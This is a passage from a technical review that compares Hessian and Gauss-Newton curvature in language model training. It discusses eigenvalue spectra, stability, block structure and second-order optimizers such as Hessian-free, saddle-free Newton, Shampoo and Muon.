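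The transformer has 12 layers and 150 million parameters, plus an embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors and an unembedding matrix that turns the final vectors into logits. Meterez and colleagues trained it on 3 billion tokens of web text with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running root mean square of its gradients. Three separate runs used 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences per step, each 1,024 tokens long, with the learning rate tuned for each run. The vocabulary had only 8,192 entries. With GPT-2's 50,257, the embedding and unembedding would have held 40% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in many larger models.

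They estimated the spectra of $H$ and $G$ after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, using 10 million tokens each time. They repeated the estimates after dividing both matrices by Adam's scaling factors. Adam responds to this rescaled curvature, while plain gradient descent responds to the raw curvature.

The largest eigenvalues of the raw matrices agreed at every batch size. In the runs with 1 and 64 sequences per step, the spectrum had about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a long tail. Similarly, image classifiers have one outlier per class. The eigenvectors for the large eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding matrix.

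That location helps explain the agreement, because the unembedding matrix's diagonal block of $R$ is zero. The match at the top of the spectrum is therefore partly a result of the architecture, and is weak evidence about the size of $R$ elsewhere.

### The tail

Further down, the eigenvalues of $G$ fall faster than those of $H$. Meterez and colleagues fitted a power law to the tail, with the $i$-th largest eigenvalue proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and found $\alpha \approx 0.96$ for $G$ and $\alpha \approx 0.65$ for $H$. These fits imply that between the 100,000th and the ten-millionth, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 80 for $G$ but only about 20 for $H$. If the two matrices had equal eigenvalues at the start of that range, those of $H$ would be about four times as large at the end. The estimates for $H$ have wider error bands, but the direction of the difference agrees with Papyan's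 finding that $R$ supplies much of the bulk in image classifiers.

The shape of the tail hardly depended on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling, especially for $G$, and the spectra changed little in the second half of training. Each kind of layer held a share of the tail eigenvectors roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

The tail matters because most of the loss that training could still remove lies there. On a quadratic with positive curvature, the removable loss along an eigenvector is the squared gradient component divided by twice the eigenvalue. At the end of training, after Adam's rescaling, the removable loss fell as $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for $G$ and between 0.3 and 0.6 for $H$. Much of the theory of power-law spectra assumes $\beta > 1$, which would put nearly all the removable loss in the first few directions. The highest-curvature tenth of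 a long range of directions holds only 14% of the removable loss in that range when $\beta = 0.15$, and 28% when $\beta = 0.45$. Using $G$ instead of $H$ therefore changes the estimate of where the removable loss lies, as well as the estimate of the curvature there.

### After Adam's rescaling

$H$ and $G$ differ much more after Adam's rescaling. The rescaled $H$ had negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as its positive ones in the run with 64 sequences per step, and considerably larger ones in the run with 1,024. $G$ cannot have negative eigenvalues with or without the rescaling, so in the large-batch run it gives the wrong sign to the strongest curvature in the rescaled $H$.

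The eigenvectors of these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the input weight matrices of the MLPs. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, which respond to very few tokens. If a neuron stays inactive for long enough, Adam's running average of its squared gradients decays towards zero, and dividing by the square root of that average magnifies the curvature in the neuron's weights. Embeddings of rare tokens have the same problem.

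A calculation for a single weight shows why this magnification favours $R$. Suppose one logit has a predicted probability of ½, so the output Hessian is ¼ and the output error is ½ or −½, and the errors average −0.1 instead of cancelling. Suppose also that the logit's first and second derivatives with respect to the weight are both 1 if the weight feeds an active neuron, and both 0.01 if it feeds a nearly dead one.

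| | Active neuron | Nearly dead neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| $R$ | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| Adam's divisor | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| $G$ after rescaling | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| $R$ after rescaling | −0.2 | −0.2 |

$G$ contains the first derivative squared, while $R$ and Adam's divisor each contain a derivative only once. Rescaling therefore restores $R$ to full size at the dead neuron but leaves $G$ small. Before rescaling, the positive curvature at the active neuron is 250 times as large as the negative curvature at the dead one, and afterwards it is 2.5 times as large. If the neuron has been silent long enough for the running average to decay, the divisor is smaller still, and the negative curvature can become the largest in the network. With errors of the opposite sign, $R$ would produce large positive eigenvalues in the same place, and the rescaled $H$ of the large-batch run also had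 large positive eigenvalues.

This explanation remains a hypothesis, and the effect also occurs with $G$. When Meterez and colleagues trained on a quadratic built from $G$ with Adam's scaling factors frozen, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike, so they had to remove the 1% of sequences with the largest rescaled contribution to $G$.

### Two local models without the residual term

They also asked how long a local approximation can replace the real loss during training. They used the two approximations that Roulet and Blondel distinguish, both of which omit $R$. One linearises the network around a checkpoint and keeps the exact cross-entropy. The other also expands the cross-entropy to second order, which gives a quadratic with curvature $G$.

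From checkpoints at every 10% of the original run, training continued on each local model for another 10% of the token budget, with the same Adam state and learning-rate schedule as the original run. The resulting weights, averaged over recent steps, were then evaluated on the real network. The table gives the share of the total token budget for which the reduction in loss stayed within 10% of the original run's. The largest possible value is 10%, the length of each continuation.

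| Sequences per step | Local model | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic with $G$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic with $G$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic with $G$ | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

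The linearised network keeps the exact loss, so when it fails, the cause must be the network's own curvature. Early in training, it fails almost at once. Halfway through, it lasts for about 29,000 steps (1% of the training budget) in the run with one sequence per step, but only about 66 steps (2.3%) in the run with 1,024 sequences per step.

When the quadratic fails but the linearised network does not, the error comes from the higher derivatives of the cross-entropy, because the output Hessian changes as the logits move. At the halfway checkpoint, this makes the quadratic fail immediately in the two smaller-batch runs. At 70% of training, it still shortens the range over which the quadratic is useful by between a third and three quarters. Restoring $R$ to the quadratic would not remove this part of the error, because the second derivatives at the checkpoint do not capture it.

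The falling learning rate is a simpler possible explanation than a small $R$ for the good results near the end of training. It was dropping towards a tenth of its peak, so the weights moved less and any local model would be more accurate. In runs with a constant learning rate, the local models followed training very poorly, and Meterez and colleagues leave the reason open. The failure of the linearised network does not directly measure $R$ either, because it includes every change in the Jacobian along the way.

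### Why a quadratic with the full Hessian diverges

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found that a quadratic with the full $H$ fails to predict training over many steps, although it is more accurate than one with $G$ for small steps. They trained GPT-style models of 43 million to 787 million parameters on several text data sets, mostly with a variant of Adam, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. They measured only $H$, which always had some negative curvature. Training on the quadratic expansion diverged at every learning rate, while the real training stayed stable.

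Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $-\lambda$, each step of gradient descent on the quadratic multiplies the distance from the stationary point by $1 + \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the largest positive eigenvalue is $2/\eta$, the usual limit of stability, and the most negative one is a tenth of that size, the distance along the most negative direction grows by 20% per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but does not prevent it. On the real loss, the descent soon ends because the curvature changes as the weights move.

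Cai and colleagues found that after the first phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They call the combination of small negative curvature and a divergent quadratic the "edge of convexity". Their result conflicts with that of Meterez and colleagues, who also measured the Hessian after Adam's rescaling but found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones, or larger, at ordinary batch sizes.

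Sampling may account for part of the gap. The smallest eigenvalue of a Hessian computed on a sample is, on average, at or below the true one, because the minimum is taken over all directions, including those where noise lowers the curvature. Cai and colleagues therefore drew fresh batches throughout the estimate. Meterez and colleagues used a fixed set of 10 million tokens and checked it against 100 million, but they show this comparison only for $G$, which contains no labels and so lacks the main source of noise in $R$. Even 10 million tokens may include only a few that activate a nearly dead neuron. The studies also differ in that only Cai and colleagues used weight decay, while Meterez and colleagues included each layer's learning-rate multiplier in the matrix. Nobody has applied both methods to the same model.

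Each group needed a convex substitute for $H$ to study stability. Meterez and colleagues used $G$. Cai and colleagues kept $H$ and added a penalty on the distance from the checkpoint, just strong enough to raise the most negative eigenvalue to zero. The penalty raises every other eigenvalue by the same amount. If the most negative eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the largest, a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature ends up with about a hundred times its true curvature. This shift hardly affects a test for instability, which depends on the steepest directions, but in any longer simulation it would nearly stop movement along the flat ones.

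### The largest stable learning rate

With this penalty in place, Cai and colleagues simulated short stretches of training at learning rates near the one in use. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual rate and diverged slightly above it. In one example, it was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times. This extends the edge of stability, which Cohen and colleagues found in small networks trained on the full data set, to language models trained on random batches. The effect sometimes disappeared after a large cut in the learning rate. In their smallest model, it was common with 512 or 1,024 sequences per step and rare with 256.

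Meterez and colleagues ran a similar test on the quadratic with $G$, varying both the batch size and the learning rate and repeating each setting with ten random orderings of the data. In all three runs, the actual settings were within a factor of two of the point of divergence. With 1 or 64 sequences per step, the ratio of learning rate to batch size set the limit, so the noise in the batches caused the instability. With 1,024 sequences, the learning rate alone set the limit. They argue that Cai and colleagues missed the instability at small batch sizes because their simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which covers very few tokens when batches are small.

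At large batch sizes, the two convex substitutes therefore agree, although one comes from $H$ and the other from $G$. This is expected if $H$ and $G$ share their largest positive eigenvalues, and it matches the earlier measurements on CIFAR-10, where $G$ predicted the sharpness closely. $G$ is probably an adequate substitute for $H$ if the only goal is to choose a safe learning rate for a language model.

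### Models with 12 to 120 billion weights

Measurements on much larger models exist only for $H$, and they show more negative curvature. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, spread exact Hessian-vector products over eight GPUs and applied the Lanczos method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a larger model's outputs. The estimated eigenvalues ran from about −82,000 to 21,000 on a sample of Wikipedia text and from about −72,000 to 24,000 on a sample of news text.

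In both samples, the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue is more than three times the size of its largest positive one, and $R$ must have an eigenvalue at least as negative. If these numbers are right, $G$ has the wrong sign along the direction of strongest curvature in the model, even before any rescaling by Adam. The raw matrices of the 150-million-parameter model showed no such pattern.

Such curvature can persist only over a very short distance. If the curvature stayed the same, an eigenvalue of −82,000 would mean that moving the weights by 0.01 along the eigenvector lowered the loss by 4.1. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, and even a far smaller model had a loss of only about 2.5 in the experiments of Meterez and colleagues.

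The estimates are also rough. Granziol took only 10 Lanczos steps from one random starting vector and did not correct the stored vectors' loss of orthogonality, which produces spurious copies of eigenvalues. One of the estimated eigenvalues for the news text has a weight of about $10^{-15}$. In a matrix with 70 billion eigenvalues, that weight corresponds to less than a ten-thousandth of one eigenvalue, so this estimated eigenvalue is probably a copy. Nearly all the weight lies in one lump near zero that 10 steps cannot resolve.

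The result depends on the amount and kind of text used for the estimate. For Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of that data. On other text, a larger sample reduced all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. One would expect this pattern if the errors cancel only in large samples of text that the model predicts with the right probabilities, which is more likely for text like its training data. The 70-billion-parameter model had been trained further to produce a different kind of output, so its probabilities on encyclopedia or news text may well be wrong.

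Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, the largest model with a published Hessian spectrum. They again took 10 Lanczos steps without reorthogonalizing the vectors, on one set of Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences. They call the plot of the spectrum only indicative, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

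Their products also come from subtracting gradients, with a step of $10^{-4}$. In tests on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ gave a spectrum with clear outliers, while steps of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ gave one that resembled the spectrum of a random matrix. The step used for the large model was at the lower end of the range that worked on this model, which is nearly a thousand times smaller.

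Granziol and Juarev interpret the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the text, and suggest a link to hallucination. However, a model that has not memorised a text can still have no negative curvature on it if its probabilities are right. Large negative eigenvalues point to probabilities that do not fit this text, a sample that is too small, or numerical error, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

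### Whether the curvature is block-diagonal

Many curvature methods for large models keep only the matrix's diagonal blocks and set the rest to zero. The blocks differ between two recent papers, which is why their results seem to conflict on whether this is justified.

Granziol and Juarev tested whether whole transformer layers interact in $H$. They multiplied $H$ by a random vector, then repeated the product with every entry of the vector outside one layer set to zero, and compared the two results within that layer. If the layers did not interact, the results would be identical. For the 28-layer Qwen-0.6B on Wikipedia text, the average relative difference was 0.94 and the average cosine similarity was 0.31.

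When the vector is random, the squared relative difference estimates the share of the sum of squared entries in a layer's rows of $H$ that lies outside the layer's own block. Here it is about 89%. If all entries were equally large, it would be 27/28, or 96%. Entries within a layer are therefore larger than entries between layers, by a factor of about 3.5 in mean square, but the entries between layers make up most of the total because there are far more of them.

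The second test gave a more extreme result that is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters to write code, Granziol and Juarev measured a relative difference of 1.21 and a cosine similarity of 0.004, with much better agreement only in the last layer. They attribute this to strong coupling between layers. But if the other layers added contributions unrelated to the layer's own, the relative difference would normally stay below 1. Two unrelated vectors would give a cosine near zero and a difference above 1, so rounding errors from subtracting gradients could also have produced these values.

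Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, studied much smaller blocks. Each block holds the weights of one neuron or one class within a single layer. They considered linear classifiers and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and derived the size of the blocks at random initial weights as the amount of data and the input dimension grow together. As the number of classes $C$ increases, the blocks between different neurons or classes shrink relative to those on the diagonal:

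| Layer | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer (blocks for classes) | exactly zero | shrink as $1/C$ |
| Hidden layer (blocks for neurons) | shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$ | shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$ |

In the output layer, the size of each block follows from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. At random weights every class has a probability of about $1/C$, so the diagonal entries of this Hessian are about $1/C$ and the off-diagonal entries about $1/C^2$ in magnitude. In the hidden layer, the block for two neurons contains the sum over classes of the products of their outgoing weights. For two different neurons these products have random signs, so their sum is about $\sqrt C$ in magnitude, while for a neuron with itself they are all positive and add up to about $C$.

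In 2004, Ronan Collobert attributed the block structure to cross-entropy, because its factor $p(1-p)$ goes to zero as a classifier improves. Dong and colleagues point out that with two classes this factor multiplies the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks equally, so it cannot make the off-diagonal blocks small relative to the diagonal ones. In their experiments, the structure was visible with 500 classes under both squared error and cross-entropy, and absent with two classes.

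Dong and colleagues' result concerns $H$, but it also holds for $G$, because the two have the same within-layer blocks in a ReLU network. It does not bound the curvature between layers. It also compares a single off-diagonal block with a diagonal block, and a layer of $m$ neurons has $m - 1$ off-diagonal blocks in each row. Their combined squared size, relative to the diagonal block, grows as $m/C$. Dong and colleagues held $m$ fixed and used eight neurons in their experiments. They conjecture that in deeper networks each layer's number of outputs takes the place of $C$. If so, an MLP with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 outputs would have about as much squared curvature off the diagonal as on it.

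| | Granziol and Juarev | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | $H$ | $H$, equal to $G$ within a layer |
| One block | a whole transformer layer | one neuron or one class |
| Networks | language models of 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, trained | linear and one-hidden-layer networks, theory at random weights |
| Finding | most squared curvature lies between blocks | each off-diagonal block shrinks as classes increase |

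The same difference between the size of single entries and their combined size matters in Granziol's test of whether the Hessian is sparse. In one column of the Hessian of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 94% of the entries were smaller than $10^{-8}$, and in five other columns more than 99% were. However, 12 billion entries of $10^{-8}$ make a vector of length about 0.001. Whether this is negligible depends on the size of the few larger entries.

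Curvature between layers can come from either $G$ or $R$, and the test on whole layers does not distinguish them. In the small cross-entropy networks of Dong and colleagues, a striped pattern appeared between the two layers at the start of training and then faded. Their formula for the pattern has the output errors as a factor, so the pattern is part of $R$, and it fades because the network learns to fit its labels. In a language model, the cross-layer part of $R$ becomes small only to the extent that the errors cancel, and nobody has measured that part separately in a trained transformer.

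## Training with Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian

Most researchers who have tried both matrices in training prefer the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ to the Hessian $H$, even though $G$ gives the wrong curvature in many directions. One reason is that negative curvature in $H$ can send a Newton step uphill, but this may not be the only one.

### Why a Newton step can climb

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with a negative eigenvalue, the Newton step points opposite to the gradient descent step, as on the saddle in the first section. In the two-weight network $z = ab$ with squared error and a target of 4, the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(-3, -3)$ and the eigenvalue of $H$ along $(1, 1)$ is −1. Gradient descent raises both weights, which lowers the loss, but Newton's method lowers both by 3. Along this step the loss climbs from 4.5 to 8 at the origin, then falls to zero at $(-2, -2)$, another solution.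 A step one third as long would end exactly on the saddle at the origin.

From $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the loss is 7.03, Newton's method instead converges to the saddle, moving both weights to −0.08 in the first step and to 0.0002 in the second. The table compares one step from this point under several rules. Saddle-free Newton divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue, and clipped Newton takes no step along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues.

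| Rule | Divisor along (1, 1) | Each weight after the step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | −3.25 | −0.08 | 7.98 |
| Newton with damping 5 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Clipped Newton | no step | 0.50 | 7.03 |
| Saddle-free Newton | 3.25 | 1.08 | 4.03 |
| Gauss-Newton | 0.5 | 4.25 | 98.9 |
| Gauss-Newton with damping 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

The damping constants are arbitrary, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Only the undamped Newton step goes in the wrong direction, but the undamped Gauss-Newton step goes much too far.

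### Why a damped Gauss-Newton step starts downhill

With a damping constant $\lambda$, the Gauss-Newton step is $d = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The slope of the loss along this step is

$$g^\top d = -\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{\gamma_i + \lambda},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of $G$ and $g_i$ is the gradient's component along its eigenvector. No $\gamma_i$ is negative, so every denominator is at least $\lambda$ and the slope is negative unless the gradient is zero. A short enough step along $d$ therefore always lowers the loss. If the gradient comes from a batch of examples, the guarantee covers only the loss on that batch.

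The same formula holds for $H$ with its own eigenvalues, but any eigenvalue below $-\lambda$ contributes a term that raises the loss, which the other terms may or may not outweigh. To rule out such terms, $\lambda$ must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Damping this strong slows progress in the other directions, as Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. Suppose the most negative eigenvalue is −3.25 and $\lambda$ is 4. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01, the step covers 0.25% of the distance to the minimum of the quadratic. With $G$, a damping constant of 0.01 would also rule out such terms, and the step would cover half the distance.

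The guarantee covers only the initial slope, so methods based on $G$ still have to control the step length. Most do this with damping, a line search (trying several step lengths and keeping the best) or both.

### Hessian-free training

*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) made steps of this kind practical for deep networks. It minimises the damped quadratic model with the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only matrix-vector products. The algorithm builds the step from a sequence of directions, dividing the slope in each by the curvature there. It works with $G$ for any positive damping, but with $H$ one of these curvatures can be negative, and then the quadratic has no minimum.

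After each step, Martens divides the actual change in the loss by the change that the quadratic predicted. If the ratio is below ¼, the damping constant grows by half, and if it is above ¾, the constant shrinks by a third.

The test problems were deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. On synthetic images of curves, the Hessian-free method reached a training error of 0.11 from random initial weights, while the best earlier approach, which first trained the layers one at a time, reached 0.74. These figures compare training methods, not curvature matrices. Martens gives no figures comparing $G$ with $H$, but reports that $G$ consistently gave better search directions on every problem tested, even where negative curvature was absent. If it was completely absent, the advantage of $G$ cannot come only from avoiding steps in the wrong direction.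 But a conjugate gradient run explores only some directions, so Martens may mean only that the run encountered no negative curvature.

In a later book chapter, *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever (2012) write that $G$ needs much weaker damping than $H$ and so gives much better updates. They also tried keeping $H$ and stopping conjugate gradient at the first direction of negative curvature, but did not find this particularly effective for neural networks.

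The exact method of Korbit and colleagues did better on most problems than the stochastic Gauss-Newton method of Gargiani and colleagues, which solves the damped system approximately. A Gauss-Newton method's performance therefore depends partly on how accurately it solves for the step, which makes comparisons between curvature matrices harder to interpret.

### The case for using negative curvature

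Mizutani and Dreyfus argued in 2008 that training should use negative curvature, because it marks directions in which the loss can fall. Martens replied that, in his limited experience, special routines for searching along such directions were not worth the computing time.

Dauphin and colleagues made the most detailed case for the opposing view. They start from results in statistical physics on random functions of many variables. In such a function, a point with zero gradient and a high value is almost certainly a saddle, since a local minimum would need every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. They tested this on small networks trained on shrunken images, using Newton's method to find points of zero gradient because it is attracted to saddles. Points with higher error had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. Many eigenvalues were also close to zero, so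 the saddles lie on plateaus where gradient descent is slow.

"Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization" criticises $G$ and the Fisher matrix on the same grounds. Near a saddle with strong negative curvature, the residual term $R$ can dominate the Hessian, so dividing by the Fisher matrix gives steps of the wrong size. The paper also cites Mizutani and Dreyfus, who found that when the matrix is close to singular, the Gauss-Newton direction can become nearly orthogonal to the gradient, and training then stops at a point where the gradient is not zero.

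Their remedy, the saddle-free Newton method, divides by the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The justification is that the linear approximation of the loss should be trusted only where the second-order term, positive or negative, is small. For a step $d$, the size of that term is at most $\tfrac12 d^\top |H| d$, where $|H|$ has the same eigenvectors as $H$ and the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Minimising the linear approximation with a limit on this quantity gives a step proportional to $-|H|^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the gradient.

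The method still needs damping because the divisor reaches zero wherever the curvature changes sign. In the two-weight network, the first saddle-free step from $(0.5, 0.5)$ ends at a point where the curvature along $(1, 1)$ is small, at −0.52. A second undamped step would send both weights to about 7 and raise the loss to almost 1,000.

For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues applied saddle-free Newton within a subspace of 500 directions found with the Lanczos method. They trained an autoencoder with seven hidden layers on handwritten digits by stochastic gradient descent until it stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Continuing with saddle-free Newton lowered the error to 0.57, while the best published result, from Martens's Hessian-free method, was 0.69. Saddle-free Newton also escaped a plateau on a small recurrent network that predicts text character by character, where a damped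 Newton method made little progress from the same point.

These results show that negative curvature can be useful, at least for squared error at a high loss, where $R$ is large. They do not show that $|H|$ is better than $G$, because the 0.69 came from a separate study with a different starting point and a different amount of computation.

### Optimizers that approximate G

Several optimizers for large models are related to $G$, although they compute only gradients. For each layer's weight matrix, with gradient $M$, Shampoo keeps running sums $P$ of $MM^\top$ and $Q$ of $M^\top M$, and steps along $P^{-1/4} M Q^{-1/4}$. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (Morwani, Shapira and Vyas, 2024) shows that the square of Shampoo's preconditioner is one step of an iterative algorithm for finding the best approximation of $G$, or of the gradients' second moment, by a product of two small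 matrices. In the paper's experiments, one step came close to the best approximation. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) derives the same two factors by minimising an upper bound on the distance to the Fisher matrix. SOAP runs Adam in the eigenvector basis of Shampoo's factors. Muon keeps the singular vectors of the averaged gradient matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1. Without the averaging, this is what Shampoo would do if $P$ and $Q$ contained only the current batch. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all leave out curvature between layers and the second derivatives in $R$. In practice they use the recorded labels, so they resemble the empirical Fisher more than $G$.

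### The full Gauss-Newton step in language models

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much faster training would be without such approximations. They trained transformers of 45 million and 150 million parameters, built like Meta's LLaMA models, on web text. They started every run from a checkpoint trained with Adam on 5% of the usual number of tokens.

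Even a 45-million-parameter model is too large to store $G$, so they found the step by optimisation:

1. They built the quadratic model with curvature $G$ from the linearised network. Its minimum is the Gauss-Newton step.
2. They ran Muon on the quadratic, drawing a new small batch for each of its steps.
3. They tried five step lengths between a quarter and all of the resulting weight change, and kept the one with the lowest loss on the real network.

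The 150-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 such updates. A layerwise version of Gauss-Newton, which linearises the network in one layer's weights at a time and ignores curvature between layers, needed 78. SOAP needed 292, and Muon needed about 16 times as many as full Gauss-Newton. Each method used a batch so large that a larger one would hardly reduce the number of steps. This batch was 240 million tokens for SOAP and full Gauss-Newton.

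When Abreu and colleagues trained on a fixed total of 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP did about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 updates, while Adam ended above 4.4.

The 54 updates count only changes to the real network. At 240 million tokens per update, each one contains about 1,800 Muon steps on the quadratic, which run one after another. Abreu and colleagues say the whole procedure takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and they describe it as a way to measure what better approximations could achieve.

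The layerwise result is surprising because Granziol and Juarev found that most of the Hessian's squared curvature lies between layers, yet training without the between-layer curvature in $G$ took only about 1.4 times as many steps. The gap between 78 and 292 steps therefore suggests that better approximations within each layer could achieve most of the gain.

Abreu and colleagues also trained with the exact cross-entropy on the linearised network instead of its second-order expansion. This version did not need a line search, but its final loss was almost the same. Meterez and colleagues found larger differences between the two local models when they trained on each for up to a tenth of a run. Abreu and colleagues, by contrast, linearised the network again for every update, and the line search in their second-order version could correct a step that was too long.

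They did not run a Hessian baseline. Their results show that $G$ is useful for training language models, but not that it is close to $H$ or that adding $R$ back would make the steps worse. A baseline with $H$ would need a different procedure, because the quadratic model built from $H$ may have no minimum.

### Steps in the space of outputs

In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) argue that Gauss-Newton is a different method from Newton's, not a version of it that takes less computation. They base this on how the network's outputs, rather than its weights, change during training.

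Let $f$ be the list of all outputs on all training examples, $\delta$ the list of their output errors, $J$ the Jacobian of the whole list, and $A$ the matrix with the examples' output Hessians along its diagonal. For very small steps, a weight change $\dot w$ changes the outputs by $\dot f = J\dot w$. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent sets $\dot w = -J^\top\delta$, so

$$\dot f = -JJ^\top\delta.$$

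The matrix $JJ^\top$ depends on how the network is parameterized. It couples the errors of different examples and makes some combinations of them shrink much faster than others.

Gauss-Newton multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $J^\top A J$. If the network has enough weights to change every output independently, the factors of $J$ cancel:

$$\dot f = -J\,(J^\top A J)^{\dagger} J^\top \delta = -A^{-1}\delta.$$

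The dagger stands for the inverse restricted to directions with nonzero eigenvalues. The result is the step Newton's method would take if it could adjust the outputs directly. If the network cannot change every output independently, Gauss-Newton takes the closest change the network can produce, measuring distance with $A$.

For Newton's method the matrix in the middle is $J^\top A J + R$. The factors of $J$ no longer cancel, so the change in the outputs still depends on how the weights enter the network. In the two-weight network at $(1, 1)$, the output is 1 and the target is 4. To first order, the Gauss-Newton step of 1.5 in each weight changes the output by 3, which equals the error. The Newton step of −3 in each weight changes it by −6.

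The mismatch $e$ between prediction and target is $f - y$ for squared error and $p - y$ for cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy the probabilities change at the rate $A\dot f$, and this factor of $A$ cancels the $A^{-1}$ in the Gauss-Newton step. Best McKay and colleagues also consider a simpler matrix, $J^\top J$, which omits the output Hessian $A$.

| Method | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
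| Gradient descent | $\dot e = -JJ^\top e$ | $\dot e = -A\,JJ^\top e$ |
| Gauss-Newton | $\dot e = -e$ | $\dot e = -e$ |
| $J^\top J$ in place of $G$ | $\dot e = -e$ | $\dot e = -A e$ |

With $G$, the theory predicts that every component of the mismatch decays exponentially at the same rate under both losses. With $J^\top J$ under cross-entropy, the decay slows as the predictions become confident, because $A$ goes to zero. For a single logit, reducing the mismatch from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 4.6 units of training time with $G$ and about 9,900 with $J^\top J$.

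These equations assume infinitely small steps and enough weights. Best McKay and colleagues therefore tested whether real training follows them.

### Newton and Gauss-Newton in small networks

In their regression test, a network with 12,951 weights learned a sum of sine waves on a square. They used the fourth power of the error as the loss so that $G$ and $J^\top J$ would differ. They computed the Newton and Gauss-Newton steps at the same weights and measured the cosine between the output changes each would produce, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction.

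| Weights taken from a run with | Cosine at loss $10^{-2}$ | Cosine at loss $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Newton | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| $J^\top J$ in place of $G$ | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The two steps agree better at a lower loss, as expected if $R$ shrinks relative to $G$. A fourth-power loss exaggerates the progress, since the typical error falls only about 5.6-fold when the loss falls a thousandfold. The agreement also depends on the path, because at the same loss $R$ matters most along the path Newton's method takes. Best McKay and colleagues suggest that Newton's method tends to follow paths where $R$ continues to matter.

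Gauss-Newton ended with a mean squared error of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for Newton and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for Muon. In another test, which trained a network with 3,021 weights to solve a differential equation under squared error, Gauss-Newton reached a relative error of 0.0001. Newton's method failed to train the network even with twice as many steps, ending at a relative error of 0.99.

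They approximated each matrix by its largest eigenvalues and set every eigenvalue below a small positive tolerance to zero. Unlike the standard Newton step, theirs therefore never moved along directions of negative curvature. In the two-weight network at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the whole gradient lies in such a direction, so this method would never leave the starting point. Setting these eigenvalues to zero could therefore explain part of Newton's poor results, and perhaps why its path stayed where $R$ was large. The experiments did not include saddle-free Newton.

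Under cross-entropy, the result was the opposite of what the theory predicts. In an appendix, Best McKay and colleagues trained a network with 118,282 weights to recognise handwritten digits. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| $J^\top J$ in place of $G$ | 98.1% |
| Adam | 97.7% |
| Muon | 97.4% |
| Newton, clipped | 92.4% |
| Gauss-Newton with $G$ | 84.9% |

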